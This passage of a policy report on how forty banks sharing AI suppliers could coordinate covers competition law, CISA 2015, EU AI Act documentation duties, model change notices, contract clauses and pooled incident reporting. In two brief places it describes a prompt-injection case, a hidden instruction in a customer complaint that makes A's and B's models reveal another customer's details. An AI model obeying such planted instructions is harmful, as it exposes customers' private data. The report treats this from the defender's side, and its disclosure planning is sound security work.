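
Membership is limited to companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Banks and small vendors can't join, and the agreement gives them no right to hear what members tell each other. So if developer B discovers a way to trick language models into leaking data, B can warn A without telling the forty banks. The banks may still benefit when A repairs its model. But the agreement mostly doesn't cover ordinary errors, such as misfiled complaints.

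Unlike an ISAC, the forum has the engineers who can change the models. A sensible link between the two would be a named contact at the forum to whom an ISAC could report defects that seem to affect several developers. The contact would confirm receipt and say which developers had replied, and the ISAC would tell its members. This would require almost no resources, although developers might worry about creating a written record of faults they knew about.

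### What rivals may tell each other

The forty banks compete for customers, so competition law limits what they may tell each other and what they may agree to through any of these bodies. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing without examining its effects, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of exchanging information. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but exempts some whose benefits reach consumers.

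Neither law stops banks from discussing a faulty model. The risk depends on what else comes into the conversation:

| What a bank says to the others | Competition risk |
|---|---|
| "After Tuesday's update, A's model misfiled 6% of our fraud test cases." | Low: a technical fact that others can check |
| "Let's all send A the same list of faults and ask for a repair." | Low, if each bank stays free to buy what it likes |
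| "Let's negotiate one contract with A." | Depends on market shares and on what else the banks share |
| "We pay our vendor $90,000 and plan to cut our fees in June." | High: prices and future plans |
| "Nobody renews with A's vendors until A gives in." | High: a possible group boycott |

In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute asked the US Department of Justice whether it would object to energy companies exchanging information about cybersecurity. The Department replied in a letter that it did not intend to sue. The institute had promised to keep the exchange to security matters, to exclude prices and company plans, and not to recommend for or against any particular vendor's products. Other groups can still ask for such a letter, and the banks probably should if they plan to do more than share test results. In December 2024 the Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their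 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so a letter about a specific plan is now more useful.

The promise about vendors seriously restricts anyone who wants to press a supplier. Banks can share evidence that A's model fails, and each can then decide alone to leave, but agreeing to leave together would be legally risky. The forms of cooperation with the least legal risk are therefore the ones A can most easily ignore.

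EU rules allow more joint bargaining, at least for small groups. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to harm competition if the buyers together have at most 15% of the market where they buy and at most 15% of the market where they sell. If the forty banks make up their whole market in equal shares of 2.5%, a group of six would have exactly 15%, and all thirty-two of A's banks would have 80%.

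If a purchasing group exceeds 15%, the banks would need to examine its effects properly, but the group isn't automatically illegal. They would have a decent argument, because a complaints assistant is a tiny part of a bank's costs and buying it together would hardly help them fix mortgage prices. Their share on the buying side depends on how one defines the market. Forty banks are insignificant among customers for general-purpose models, but they could be the only customers for a complaints assistant designed for banks.

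Competition law still applies when a regulator is present. In the UK, the FCA can itself enforce it against financial firms. DORA, the EU law that requires the registers of suppliers, expressly allows financial firms to exchange information about cyber threats within trusted communities, but the arrangements must respect competition rules and business confidentiality.

The coordinating body can reduce the danger of a cartel investigation by acting as an intermediary between the banks. Each bank sends its test results to the body's staff, who remove prices and names and return a combined result. A lawyer approves the agenda and stops any discussion that turns to fees.

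### Confidentiality and liability

The banks' own contracts may cause more trouble in practice than competition law. A vendor's terms might forbid customers from publishing test results or revealing how the product works. Each bank should seek a clause that lets it report faults and test results to the coordinating body and, in confidence, to the body's other members. A bank asking alone may not get this clause. If the body gave all forty banks the same wording to request, vendors would at least get used to it, though each bank should still negotiate for itself.

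Complaint texts also contain customers' names and account details, so banks should share invented test cases that reproduce the fault instead of the originals.

Reporting a fault could also expose a bank to lawsuits. A vendor could sue over a false report that cost it business, and customers could use an accurate report to show that the bank knew about the fault and kept the assistant running. Careful wording helps against the vendor's claim, since "Our test produced these errors on this date" is easier to defend than "the product is defective". It won't help against the customers' claim if the bank did know and kept the assistant running.

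### The US law that expires every few months

The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers call CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency CISA. It lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists four benefits: protection from liability, antitrust claims, disclosure, and regulatory enforcement based on what a company shared. Members of an ISAC can have all of this without a government council.

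However, the Act covers only cybersecurity, and many AI faults aren't cybersecurity problems. If a fraudster hides instructions in a complaint so that the assistant reveals another customer's details, the banks can very probably share that technique under the Act. But they probably can't use it to share the news that an update has made the assistant worse at recognising fraud, because nobody has attacked anything. The antitrust protection also excludes price-fixing and boycotts, so it wouldn't cover a collective threat to leave A.

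This gap matters more to a body for AI supply chains than the uncertainty about the Act's renewal, which gets more attention. The Act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026. Since then it has had further lapses and short extensions. The latest extension became law on 2 September 2026 and runs to 11 December.

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

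On 8 December, three days before the Act was due to expire, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, notes that Paul is leaving the chair and that Democrats take over the committee next year, which may make a longer renewal easier.

A coordinating body can prepare for a lapse in legal protection through its membership agreement, which can require members to keep reports confidential and not to sue each other over reports made in good faith. Wiley Rein also suggests contract terms as a fallback. A contract binds only those who sign it, so it can't stop a customer or vendor from suing, or a prosecutor from bringing charges. But it lets members keep sharing technical findings while lawyers debate the rest.

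### Matching the body to the sector

| The sector's situation | Body to try first | What to settle before the first report |
|---|---|---|
| It has an active ISAC, and firms trust it | A group for AI faults inside the ISAC | Contract clauses that let members share test results |
| Several sectors depend on the same developer | A cross-sector council, or a joint group of their ISACs | Who picks members, and who can request the records |
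| Firms won't speak openly to rivals | A regulator's forum, or an ISAC whose staff hide members' names | Limits on using reports for enforcement |
| Firms are small and have little money | An existing ISAC with fees based on size | What happens to fees if a grant ends |
| One flaw affects several developers | The developers' association, through a contact at the ISAC | A date by which developers reply to the ISAC |
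| The supplier ignores everybody | None of the four alone | Which public authority has power over it |

For the forty banks, I would start with the ISAC and give the regulator's forum only the map and the combined test results. Banks can report individual mistakes to the ISAC without each one becoming a supervisory matter. If members can't be trusted to contribute, the banks may need a body that can punish them, and few ISACs have that power.

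A coordinating body can fail for years while still sending out a weekly newsletter. The clearest sign of this is that many members receive reports but never send any. Suppose each of A's thirty-two banks has a 10% chance of noticing a particular fault in a given month, independently of the others. If every bank reports what it notices, the chance that the body hears of the fault that month is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. If only four banks ever report, the chance drops to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the other twenty-eight may take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

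Small members may simply have nothing to report, so the body should ask each one to confirm every quarter that it looked. Other signs are easier to spot:

- Members send lawyers and public-affairs staff to meetings that engineers used to attend.
- Reports arrive after the fault is already in the newspapers.
- The largest banks settle problems privately with A and don't tell the rest.
- A supplier that pays for the body's events never appears in its warnings.
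- Nobody can say how many of last year's requests to suppliers led to a repair.

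## Agreeing what upstream providers must disclose

Before the coordinating body writes to developer A, its members have to agree on what to ask. Otherwise, forty banks would each send a different list, and some would demand all of A's training data because that sounds thorough. A bank that uses the complaints assistant needs much less. The table compares what such a bank needs with what a vendor learns from the EU's standard form for documenting a general-purpose model.

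| What the bank needs to know | When | What a vendor learns from the form |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and forbidden uses | Before buying | One or the other, in about 200 words, plus the usage policy |
| Test results on similar work | Before buying and at every change | Nothing |
| Known weaknesses | Before buying, then as they emerge | Nothing |
| Data sources | Before buying | Broad types, such as web pages or user data |
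| Indirect suppliers | Before buying and when they change | Any earlier model that this one builds on |
| Version history | While the system runs | Version names and release dates |
| Withdrawal date | Before buying | Nothing |

### The documentation that developers owe

The form exists because of Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, under which a developer of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation, and keep it current, for firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation should give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, as worded in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The July 2026 amendments did not change this duty.

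It has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI plans to shut down two of these older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in its API in January 2027, more than six months before that deadline.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes with the *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes beside each item on the form show whether it goes to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities or to firms building on the model. Those firms learn the broad origins of the training data and how the developer cleaned it. Only the authorities learn which languages and subjects the data covers and what checks the developer made for bias. A vendor selling a complaints assistant to Finnish banks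 would probably also want to know how much of the training data is in Finnish.

The form has no field for test results or known weaknesses, so a completed form can hardly provide the understanding that Article 53 requires. The Code partly makes up for this by letting vendors ask questions. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must publish a contact for such requests. They must also provide further information that a vendor needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days, though they may protect trade secrets. A vendor could usefully ask how often the model misses a fraud report inside a complaint about something else.

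Signatories must also update the documentation for new versions and keep old copies for ten years, which produces a version history but no warning before a change. If B released its model under a free and open-source licence and published its parameters, Article 53(1)(b) wouldn't apply to B unless the model was powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

### Cooperation along the chain

Article 25 goes further, but only for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring. Sorting complaints probably isn't one. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, added "AI model" to the list of supplies this covers. That should settle whether developers are included.

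The amendments also set out what happens when somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If a bank starts using its complaints assistant to help decide who gets a loan, for example, the bank takes on the legal duties of a provider. The vendor must then give the bank technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, which is close to what the bank wanted in the first place. But the vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, as most vendors will probably do in their terms.

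The amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties under Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A written agreement needs two parties who know about each other. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) notes that a firm that uses a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the developer. An AI agent may also call an outside web service without the operator knowing that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr leaves open whether Article 25 should cover such services.

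### What reaches a firm that only uses the product

Very little of this reaches the bank, because Article 53(1)(b) covers firms that build AI systems, so A owes its documentation to the vendor. The bank can read A's public summary of its training content. Oddly, a bank that built its own assistant on A's model would be entitled to more information than one that paid a specialist to build one.

For a high-risk product, such as a credit-scoring tool, the vendor will have to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. The bank will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. For the complaints assistant, the bank's contract determines what information it receives.

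That contract should therefore require the vendor to request A's documentation, put the bank's questions to A, and pass on the answers. The vendor will need A's permission to pass them on, because the documentation is confidential. It should ask for this before signing with A, while it still has some choice of developer.

### Evidence that hosted models change

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reports that the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. The code inside was often fine, but software that expected bare code would have failed anyway.

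Those models are long gone, but the episode is still a useful guide to what can go wrong. A new version can be better on average and still break a vendor's software or do worse on one kind of complaint. People also notice changes in a model's manner. OpenAI (2026) said it had once restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time and preferred its conversational style.

When many firms in a sector share a model, they can all go wrong together. A workshop described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) named "contagion and disruption from model updates" among the main risks. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) add that errors common to several firms may spread slowly and show up only when someone compares the firms. These are the views of invited experts, and neither set of minutes reports an actual case.

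### Change notices

A change notice is advance warning from an upstream provider that a model or service will be altered or withdrawn. The main developers now publish rules for withdrawals:

| Provider and type of model | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least six months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least three months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Possibly as little as two weeks |
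| Microsoft Azure, generally available models | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Microsoft's *Model retirements* has a similar exception for security and compliance. Under Microsoft's policy, only existing customers can keep using a model after twelve months. Anthropic committed in its 2025 documentation to at least 60 days' notice. Microsoft's approach suits a bank best, because the bank can see the withdrawal date before it buys.

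The promised notice isn't guaranteed. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027. That gave three months' notice for what appear to be generally available models, although OpenAI's six-month minimum was already in place. OpenAI may classify these models differently, or it may have relied on its exception, but it gave no reason alongside the dates.

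How much notice customers get also depends on how they access the model. Users of the ChatGPT app had about two weeks' notice, from 29 January to 13 February 2026, before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Business customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. So when a vendor tells a bank that its assistant "runs on GPT-4o", the bank still doesn't know how long the model will remain available to it.

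Withdrawal is also the easy case, since everybody notices when a model stops answering. Developers usually offer fixed versions with a date in the name, along with general names that point to whichever version is current. If the vendor uses a general name, A can replace the model behind it without withdrawing anything, and a promise about withdrawals doesn't help. A useful change notice therefore covers replacements and changes to filters or default settings as well. It should include:

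- the exact names of the old and new versions, and the date of the switch;
- what changed and why;
- results for both versions on the same tests, including the ones where the new version did worse;
- the period during which customers can use both.

How long the old and new models are both available matters more than how much notice customers get. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models before switching, and a bank with six months' notice can't do that if the new model arrives on the last day.

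### One set of demands

A common questionnaire is the least laborious way to combine the banks' demands. Suppose a vendor needs 20 hours to answer one bank's questions about its AI. If each vendor has four customers with different questionnaires, it spends 80 hours, and ten vendors spend 800. A common questionnaire reduces that total to 200. A also benefits, because it can answer once instead of receiving up to thirty-two versions of the same question through eight vendors. American universities have shared a questionnaire for technology vendors, the HECVAT, since 2016, and it now includes questions about AI.

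Shared questionnaires tend to fill up with questions that every provider can answer "yes", such as "Do you monitor your model's performance?" A question like "On what date will you withdraw this version?" is harder to answer vaguely. Even good answers need checking, which pooled audits can do.

Answers to a questionnaire may not bind anyone, so the important ones belong in the contract. Several groups have written model clauses for AI. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies, and there is a lighter set for AI that isn't high-risk. The Commission describes them as a working document with no official status. The SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from a British technology-law society, include a section on a provider's own suppliers. Article 25 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend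 model terms that take account of particular sectors, but doesn't require it to.

Model clauses can give buyers too much confidence. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells discussed an earlier draft of the EU clauses and argued that trustworthy AI would take much more than using them. Their obvious weakness is that a supplier can refuse to sign.

For financial firms in the EU, DORA deals with refusal by making some contract terms compulsory, so a bank can tell a reluctant vendor that it isn't allowed to sign without them. Under Article 30, every contract for technology services must describe the service, state where the provider will handle data, require the provider to help with incidents, and set out termination rights and notice periods. For critical or important functions, the contract must also set measurable performance targets, require the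 provider to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet them, and include audit rights and a transition period on exit.

A 2025 regulation under DORA comes even closer to requiring a change notice. A vendor planning a material change to the subcontractors behind a critical function must notify the bank and wait until the bank approves or the notice period ends without an objection. This would cover a vendor switching from B's model to A's, but probably not A replacing its own model, because the subcontractor stays the same. Extending the rule to new model versions would be a modest change to the law and would help banks a good deal.

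### Buying together

Where no law requires these terms, banks can try to negotiate them together through joint purchasing. The group negotiates one set of terms, and each member then decides whether to order under it. The EU's 15% market-share guideline for joint purchasing would suit a group of six banks. A vendor with four customers has good reason to accept a lot of paperwork to gain six more. The group could ask for change notices and test results and let each bank negotiate its own price, which would also limit the competition risk.

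It would have less effect on A, since the six banks account for less than a fifth of A's demand from this one product. But the group can require its vendor to use a developer that gives proper notice, and the vendor can build on B if A won't give it. If several groups did the same, A would start losing vendors rather than individual banks.

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three AI roundtables, for global banks, other UK banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that contract talks were slow because AI providers varied in how well they knew regulated firms' requirements. Several participants wanted the Bank to consider bringing regulated firms and technology companies together to agree on minimum standards for AI suppliers. Some thought the market would eventually produce standards, with some drawbacks in the meantime.

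Participants made the proposal, and the Bank's summary records it without adopting it. Most participants were keener on standards for their suppliers than on new rules for themselves, and saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific guidance or rules from the regulator.

In an April 2026 letter, the Bank of England told ministers that the AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a sector group the Bank co-chairs, had already published guidance for firms in May 2025, including on third parties and legal questions. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium called the group's work a useful foundation for more standards. Turning that guidance into a questionnaire would be quicker than starting a new committee.

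### What developers object to

The most common objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a fair objection when buyers ask for training data or a model's inner workings, but much weaker for the items listed at the start of this section. A model's withdrawal date isn't a trade secret, and neither is the share of fraud complaints it misfiles, since any customer can measure that. A developer can require buyers to keep more sensitive answers confidential, or show them only to an independent auditor.

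Security is a better reason for withholding some information. If A published the wording that makes its model overlook fraud, fraudsters would use it. A could tell its vendors in confidence and publish the wording after fixing the problem. Urgent security fixes also can't wait three months, so any sensible clause should exempt them and require an explanation soon afterwards.

Each old version that A keeps running also takes up chips that could serve a newer one. A single questionnaire reduces the paperwork but doesn't free up those chips. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which suggests that providers can keep old versions running for a fee. Thirty-two banks could share that fee, which would be easier than one bank paying it alone.

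Schnurr raises the more serious possibility that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive will stop supplying high-risk uses altogether, including valuable ones in medicine. He also warns against letting rules for high-risk systems become general rules for everyone who sells an input. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although he alone is responsible for its contents. The risk of suppliers withdrawing seems real for open-ended demands such as "all necessary information", but small for a fixed list of dates, versions and test results, because a supplier can work out the cost of providing these before agreeing.

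### A clause for the forty banks

The coordinating body could offer all forty banks the following wording for their vendor contracts. The "Sector Test Set" is a collection of invented complaints that the body maintains.

> The Vendor shall run the Assistant only on a fixed version of the Model whose developer promises at least three months' notice before withdrawing it. The Vendor shall forward any notice from the developer to the Bank within two working days. It shall give the Bank 60 days' notice before changing the version, and ten days' notice before changing its own instructions, filters or settings in a way that could affect how the Assistant sorts complaints, unless the Bank asks for the change sooner. At least 30 days before changing the version, the Vendor shall let the Bank use both versions and shall report how each performed on the Sector Test Set, including every type of complaint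 on which the new version did worse. If the new version misfiles more than 2% of the fraud complaints in that set, the Bank may keep the old version for as long as the developer offers it, or end the contract without penalty. The Vendor may act faster only to repair a security flaw or obey the law, and shall then inform the Bank within one working day and send the test results within ten. The Bank may share notices and results in confidence with the Coordinating Body and its members.

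Suppose A gives 92 days' notice, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. The bank hears within about four days, allowing for a weekend. The vendor has until day 62 to get the assistant working on the new model, and the bank has the last 30 days to compare the old and new versions. A preview model withdrawn with two weeks' notice would be gone before the vendor had finished, so the clause rules such models out. The clause would also rule out a developer that promised only 60 days, so the banks should check what A and B offer before they insist on three months.

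If the tests go badly, A would have only 30 days to fix the new model before the old one is withdrawn, and no contract between a bank and its vendor obliges A to try. The body can gain some time by asking the four banks that use whichever vendor finishes first to switch early. If the new model starts misrouting their fraud complaints, the other twenty-eight banks will still be on the old version.

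## Sharing reports of incidents and defects

The four banks that switch early to A's new model handle 2,000 complaints a week between them. They will know within days if it misfiles a tenth of all fraud reports. But if it makes one error per 2,000 complaints, they will get about one error a week between them, which will look like an isolated mistake. Someone has to collect these errors from many banks before anyone can see that they share a cause.

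### How long a rare error stays hidden

Suppose all thirty-two of A's banks have switched, and each handles 500 complaints a week. Each bank then gets one error every four weeks on average. A sensible bank might ignore one error but treat three as a pattern, and it would wait 12 weeks on average to see three. Together the banks get eight errors a week, so if they report every error to the coordinating body, that body will have three cases in less than three days on average.

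But banks won't notice every error, because a misfiled complaint doesn't set off an alarm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If banks notice only one error in ten, every wait becomes ten times longer:

| Average wait for three cases | One bank | Four early banks | All thirty-two |
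|---|---|---|---|
| Banks notice every error | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 2.6 days |
| Banks notice one in ten | 120 weeks | 30 weeks | 26 days |

After 120 weeks A would probably have withdrawn the model. In that time the model would have misfiled about 960 complaints across the thirty-two banks, compared with about 30 if they pooled their reports. If staff reread enough complaints to notice one error in five, the pooled wait would fall to 13 days, just as it would if another thirty-two banks joined.

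But three cases is too low a threshold for the whole sector. Suppose the old model already made one such error per 10,000 complaints. The thirty-two banks handle 16,000 complaints a week, so they would see 1.6 errors a week on average and reach three in about 13 days, even without a new fault. The body should look at the weekly rate instead. If banks notice every error and the body investigates whenever it receives six or more cases in a week, the old model would cause a false alarm about once every three years. The new fault, on top of the old errors, would trigger an investigation in its first week about 92% of the time. These figures assume that errors occur independently. If banks notice only one error in ten, the body would need a lower threshold and a longer period, such as a month.

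### One report from start to finish

A bank employee finds a report of a stolen card among questions about branch opening hours. The bank moves the complaint to the right queue and calls the customer. Then it fills in the coordinating body's form, which should be short enough to finish in twenty minutes:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and route | Exact version name, vendor, cloud company |
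| Dates | Began 2 March (estimated); noticed 9 March (known) |
| Fault | Fraud report sent to the wrong queue |
| Test case | An invented complaint that reproduces the fault |
| Frequency | One error in 50 complaints checked, out of 500 handled |
| Effect | Card blocked two days late; $400 lost |
| The bank's own recent changes | None |
| Who may see this | A sharing label |

The body needs the number of complaints checked to calculate a rate. Each date also needs a label for the event it marks. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but doesn't define those events or say how precise the dates must be. They also suggest leaving details that are hard to assess early on, such as the number of people harmed, for a later report. A bank will submit the form late if it has to establish the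 cause of the incident first.

The form mixes fixed categories with free text, though sources disagree about how much free text to include. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes the US confidential reporting system for aviation, which collects a narrative as well as categories such as weather and aircraft parts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for AI agents, recommends avoiding narrative to protect privacy and using categories broad enough that each contains a fair number of reports. The banks could collect narratives but let only the body's staff read them, sending members just the categories and the test case.

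Next, the staff remove the bank's name and any other details that could identify it. If an alert names the vendor, only four banks could have sent the report. If it also mentions a mortgage customer, perhaps only one could have. If it names A's model instead, any of thirty-two banks could have. Staff should keep the bank's contact details separately until they close the case, because they will almost certainly have questions.

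They then look for matching reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) tries to automate this step by linking new reports to known incidents in the public AI Incident Database, but with only forty banks, a person with the merged map of suppliers can probably do it by hand. If the first three reports come from customers of three different vendors, the fault is unlikely to be in one vendor's software. If all three come from the same vendor's customers, the fault is probably in that vendor's software, because a fault in A's model would produce that pattern only one time in 64.

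Three reports from A's banks are much weaker evidence against A. Those banks make up 80% of the sector, so if a fault had nothing to do with any developer, such as customers adopting new slang for a scam, three reports of it would all come from A's banks about half the time. The staff could wait for more reports, but running the test case on A's old version, A's new version and B's model would be quicker. If only A's new version fails, they have good evidence against it.

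The body now writes to A with the test case, the three results, the estimated error rate and, if the vendor agrees, the instructions the vendor gives the model. Without those instructions, A's engineers may test the complaint on the model alone, see the right answer and close the ticket. The letter asks for a repair or an explanation within ten working days and doesn't name any bank.

The body should alert the sector the same day, before A replies. It should tell A's thirty-two banks which complaints to check by hand, and distinguish what it knows from what it is still guessing. The eight banks that use B need a copy too, in case they are about to switch to A. If the alert proves wrong, the body should send a correction to everyone who received it, so that banks don't keep checking complaints unnecessarily.

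Before closing the case, the body should ask banks with different vendors to run the test case on the repaired version, rather than take A's word that the fix works. The banks also need to search complaints received since the update for fraud reports still in the wrong queue. A customer may still be waiting for help a month after A fixes the model, so the record needs separate dates for the repair and for the end of the harm. Finally, the body tells each reporting bank what happened, because banks that never hear back will probably stop reporting. If A refuses to act, the case goes to an authority that can compel it to.

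### Who may pass a report on

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may share a document. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. The current version, from 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber:

| Label | Who may see it | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it | The name of the bank that reported |
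| Amber + strict | The recipient's organisation, for those who need it | Wording that makes the model overlook fraud |
| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | A warning from a security company that also protects small banks |
| Green | The recipient's community, but not the public | The alert to the forty banks |
| Clear | Anyone | A summary after the repair |

Under the amber label, a bank can't forward a warning to its AI vendor, the company best placed to add a filter. The bank may pass the warning to its clients, which the protocol defines as those who receive security services from it, but the vendor is a supplier. The body can solve this by sending the warning to vendors itself or by writing "may be shared with your vendor" under the label. It also needs to say who belongs to the "community" that may receive green warnings. The labels have no legal force of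 their own, so the membership agreement should require members to respect them.

Sometimes a flaw affects several suppliers, and warning one publicly would expose the others' customers. Suppose a bank finds that a hidden instruction in a complaint makes both A's and B's models reveal another customer's details. The body would tell A and B in confidence on the same day and agree on a publication date with them. It would give vendors a filter shortly before that date, and publish once both repairs work. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The parties should also agree in advance what to do if the news leaks or criminals start using the flaw, since either is a good reason to publish early.

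Flaws reported in private sometimes become public earlier than planned. In 2017 researchers told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let programs read data they shouldn't. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out part of the problem and the flaws were made public on 3 January. AI developers may need less secrecy than chip makers did, because a developer can repair a model on its own servers without millions of people having to install an update. That advantage disappears if the model's parameters are public and vendors run their own copies.

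Most errors in the complaints assistant don't need an embargo. If the model misfiles fraud reports at random, criminals gain nothing from knowing it, and more complaints are misfiled each day the error is kept secret.

### Why firms withhold reports

Suppose a report costs a bank $3,000 to prepare, including a lawyer's time, and saves each of A's thirty-two banks $1,000 by speeding up a repair. The sector gains $29,000 overall, but the bank that reports loses $2,000. If a shorter form and an agreed legal wording cut the cost to $600, the bank gains $400 and has a financial reason to report.

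*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models how firms share information about cyberattacks. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and can also benefit from what other firms have learned. When firms share, each spends less because it gets part of its protection from the others. Security may still improve, since a given level of protection costs less. But each firm would rather free-ride on the others, and if nothing prevents this, the arrangement fails and firms invest too little.

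Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a different conclusion about spending. In their model, firms compete for customers and risk leaking damaging information when they share. A firm that shares more has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is worth more to larger firms. It is also worth more in more competitive industries, which is surprising because companies are usually reluctant to confide in rivals.

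Both papers are mathematical models and can't predict how the forty banks will behave. Their disagreement matters because a body that makes members careless could end up with nobody looking for faults. Using the earlier figures, if joining made each bank check half as carefully, so that it noticed one error in twenty instead of one in ten, the thirty-two banks would wait about 52 days for three cases. That is twice as long as before but still far less than the 120 weeks that a careful bank would wait alone. The body should worry more about banks that notice errors and don't report them than about banks that check less carefully.

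Banks may be more willing to report A's faults than their own security breaches, because the faults embarrass A more than the banks. But confidentiality still matters. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which argues for a global database of significant AI incidents in finance, concludes from medicine and aviation that organisations report more readily when a scheme protects their business information.

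### Voluntary schemes

In the US, CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments. In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* after two exercises with government agencies and AI companies. According to CISA, the playbook guides partners on sharing AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities, sets out the protections for what they share, and explains what the agency does with that information. This explanation is useful because a company's lawyers will ask where a report goes.

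The playbook is voluntary and, like the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, covers only cybersecurity. Judging by EU figures, that would leave out most major technology incidents in finance, since only 10% of those that financial firms reported in 2025 involved cybersecurity.

The best-known voluntary scheme is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This matters because NASA, unlike the FAA, can't suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days. The banks' scheme would need to offer something in return for reports too. A supervisor could, for example,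 treat a prompt report as evidence that the bank's controls work.

*Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI from aviation. It recommends separating reporting from liability and making operators, regulators and investigators separate organisations. Otherwise, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Airlines also pool data about ordinary flights through ASIAS, a programme the FAA started in 2007. They contribute flight-recorder data and staff reports, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses them. An airline can see how often its planes approach a runway too fast compared with the industry average, but can't see any particular rival's figures. The banks could do the same with error rates. A bank that finds one misfiled fraud report per 2,000 complaints can't tell from its records whether the model or its own settings are causing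 the errors. If the other thirty-one find one per 20,000, it should check its settings first.

The usual example of what this kind of cooperation can achieve is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government formed in the late 1990s. CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. The FAA says the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

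It is hard to know how much of that fall CAST caused. Fatal crashes were already rare, so a single accident could change the percentage a good deal. Over the same years, airlines replaced old planes and regulators required better equipment to warn crews that they were about to hit the ground. CAST had recommended some of those changes, but some would have happened anyway, and there was no control group. ASIAS deserves even less of the credit, since it began a year before the period ended. CAST worked mainly by studying past accidents and persuading airlines to adopt specific fixes, so the lesson for the banks is that somebody has to act on the reports.

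In January 2025 a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in about three years of existing data. Nobody had put that data together and moved the helicopters before the collision.

### Compulsory reporting under DORA

As well as making EU financial firms keep registers of their suppliers, DORA requires them to report major technology incidents to their supervisors. The report arrives in three parts:

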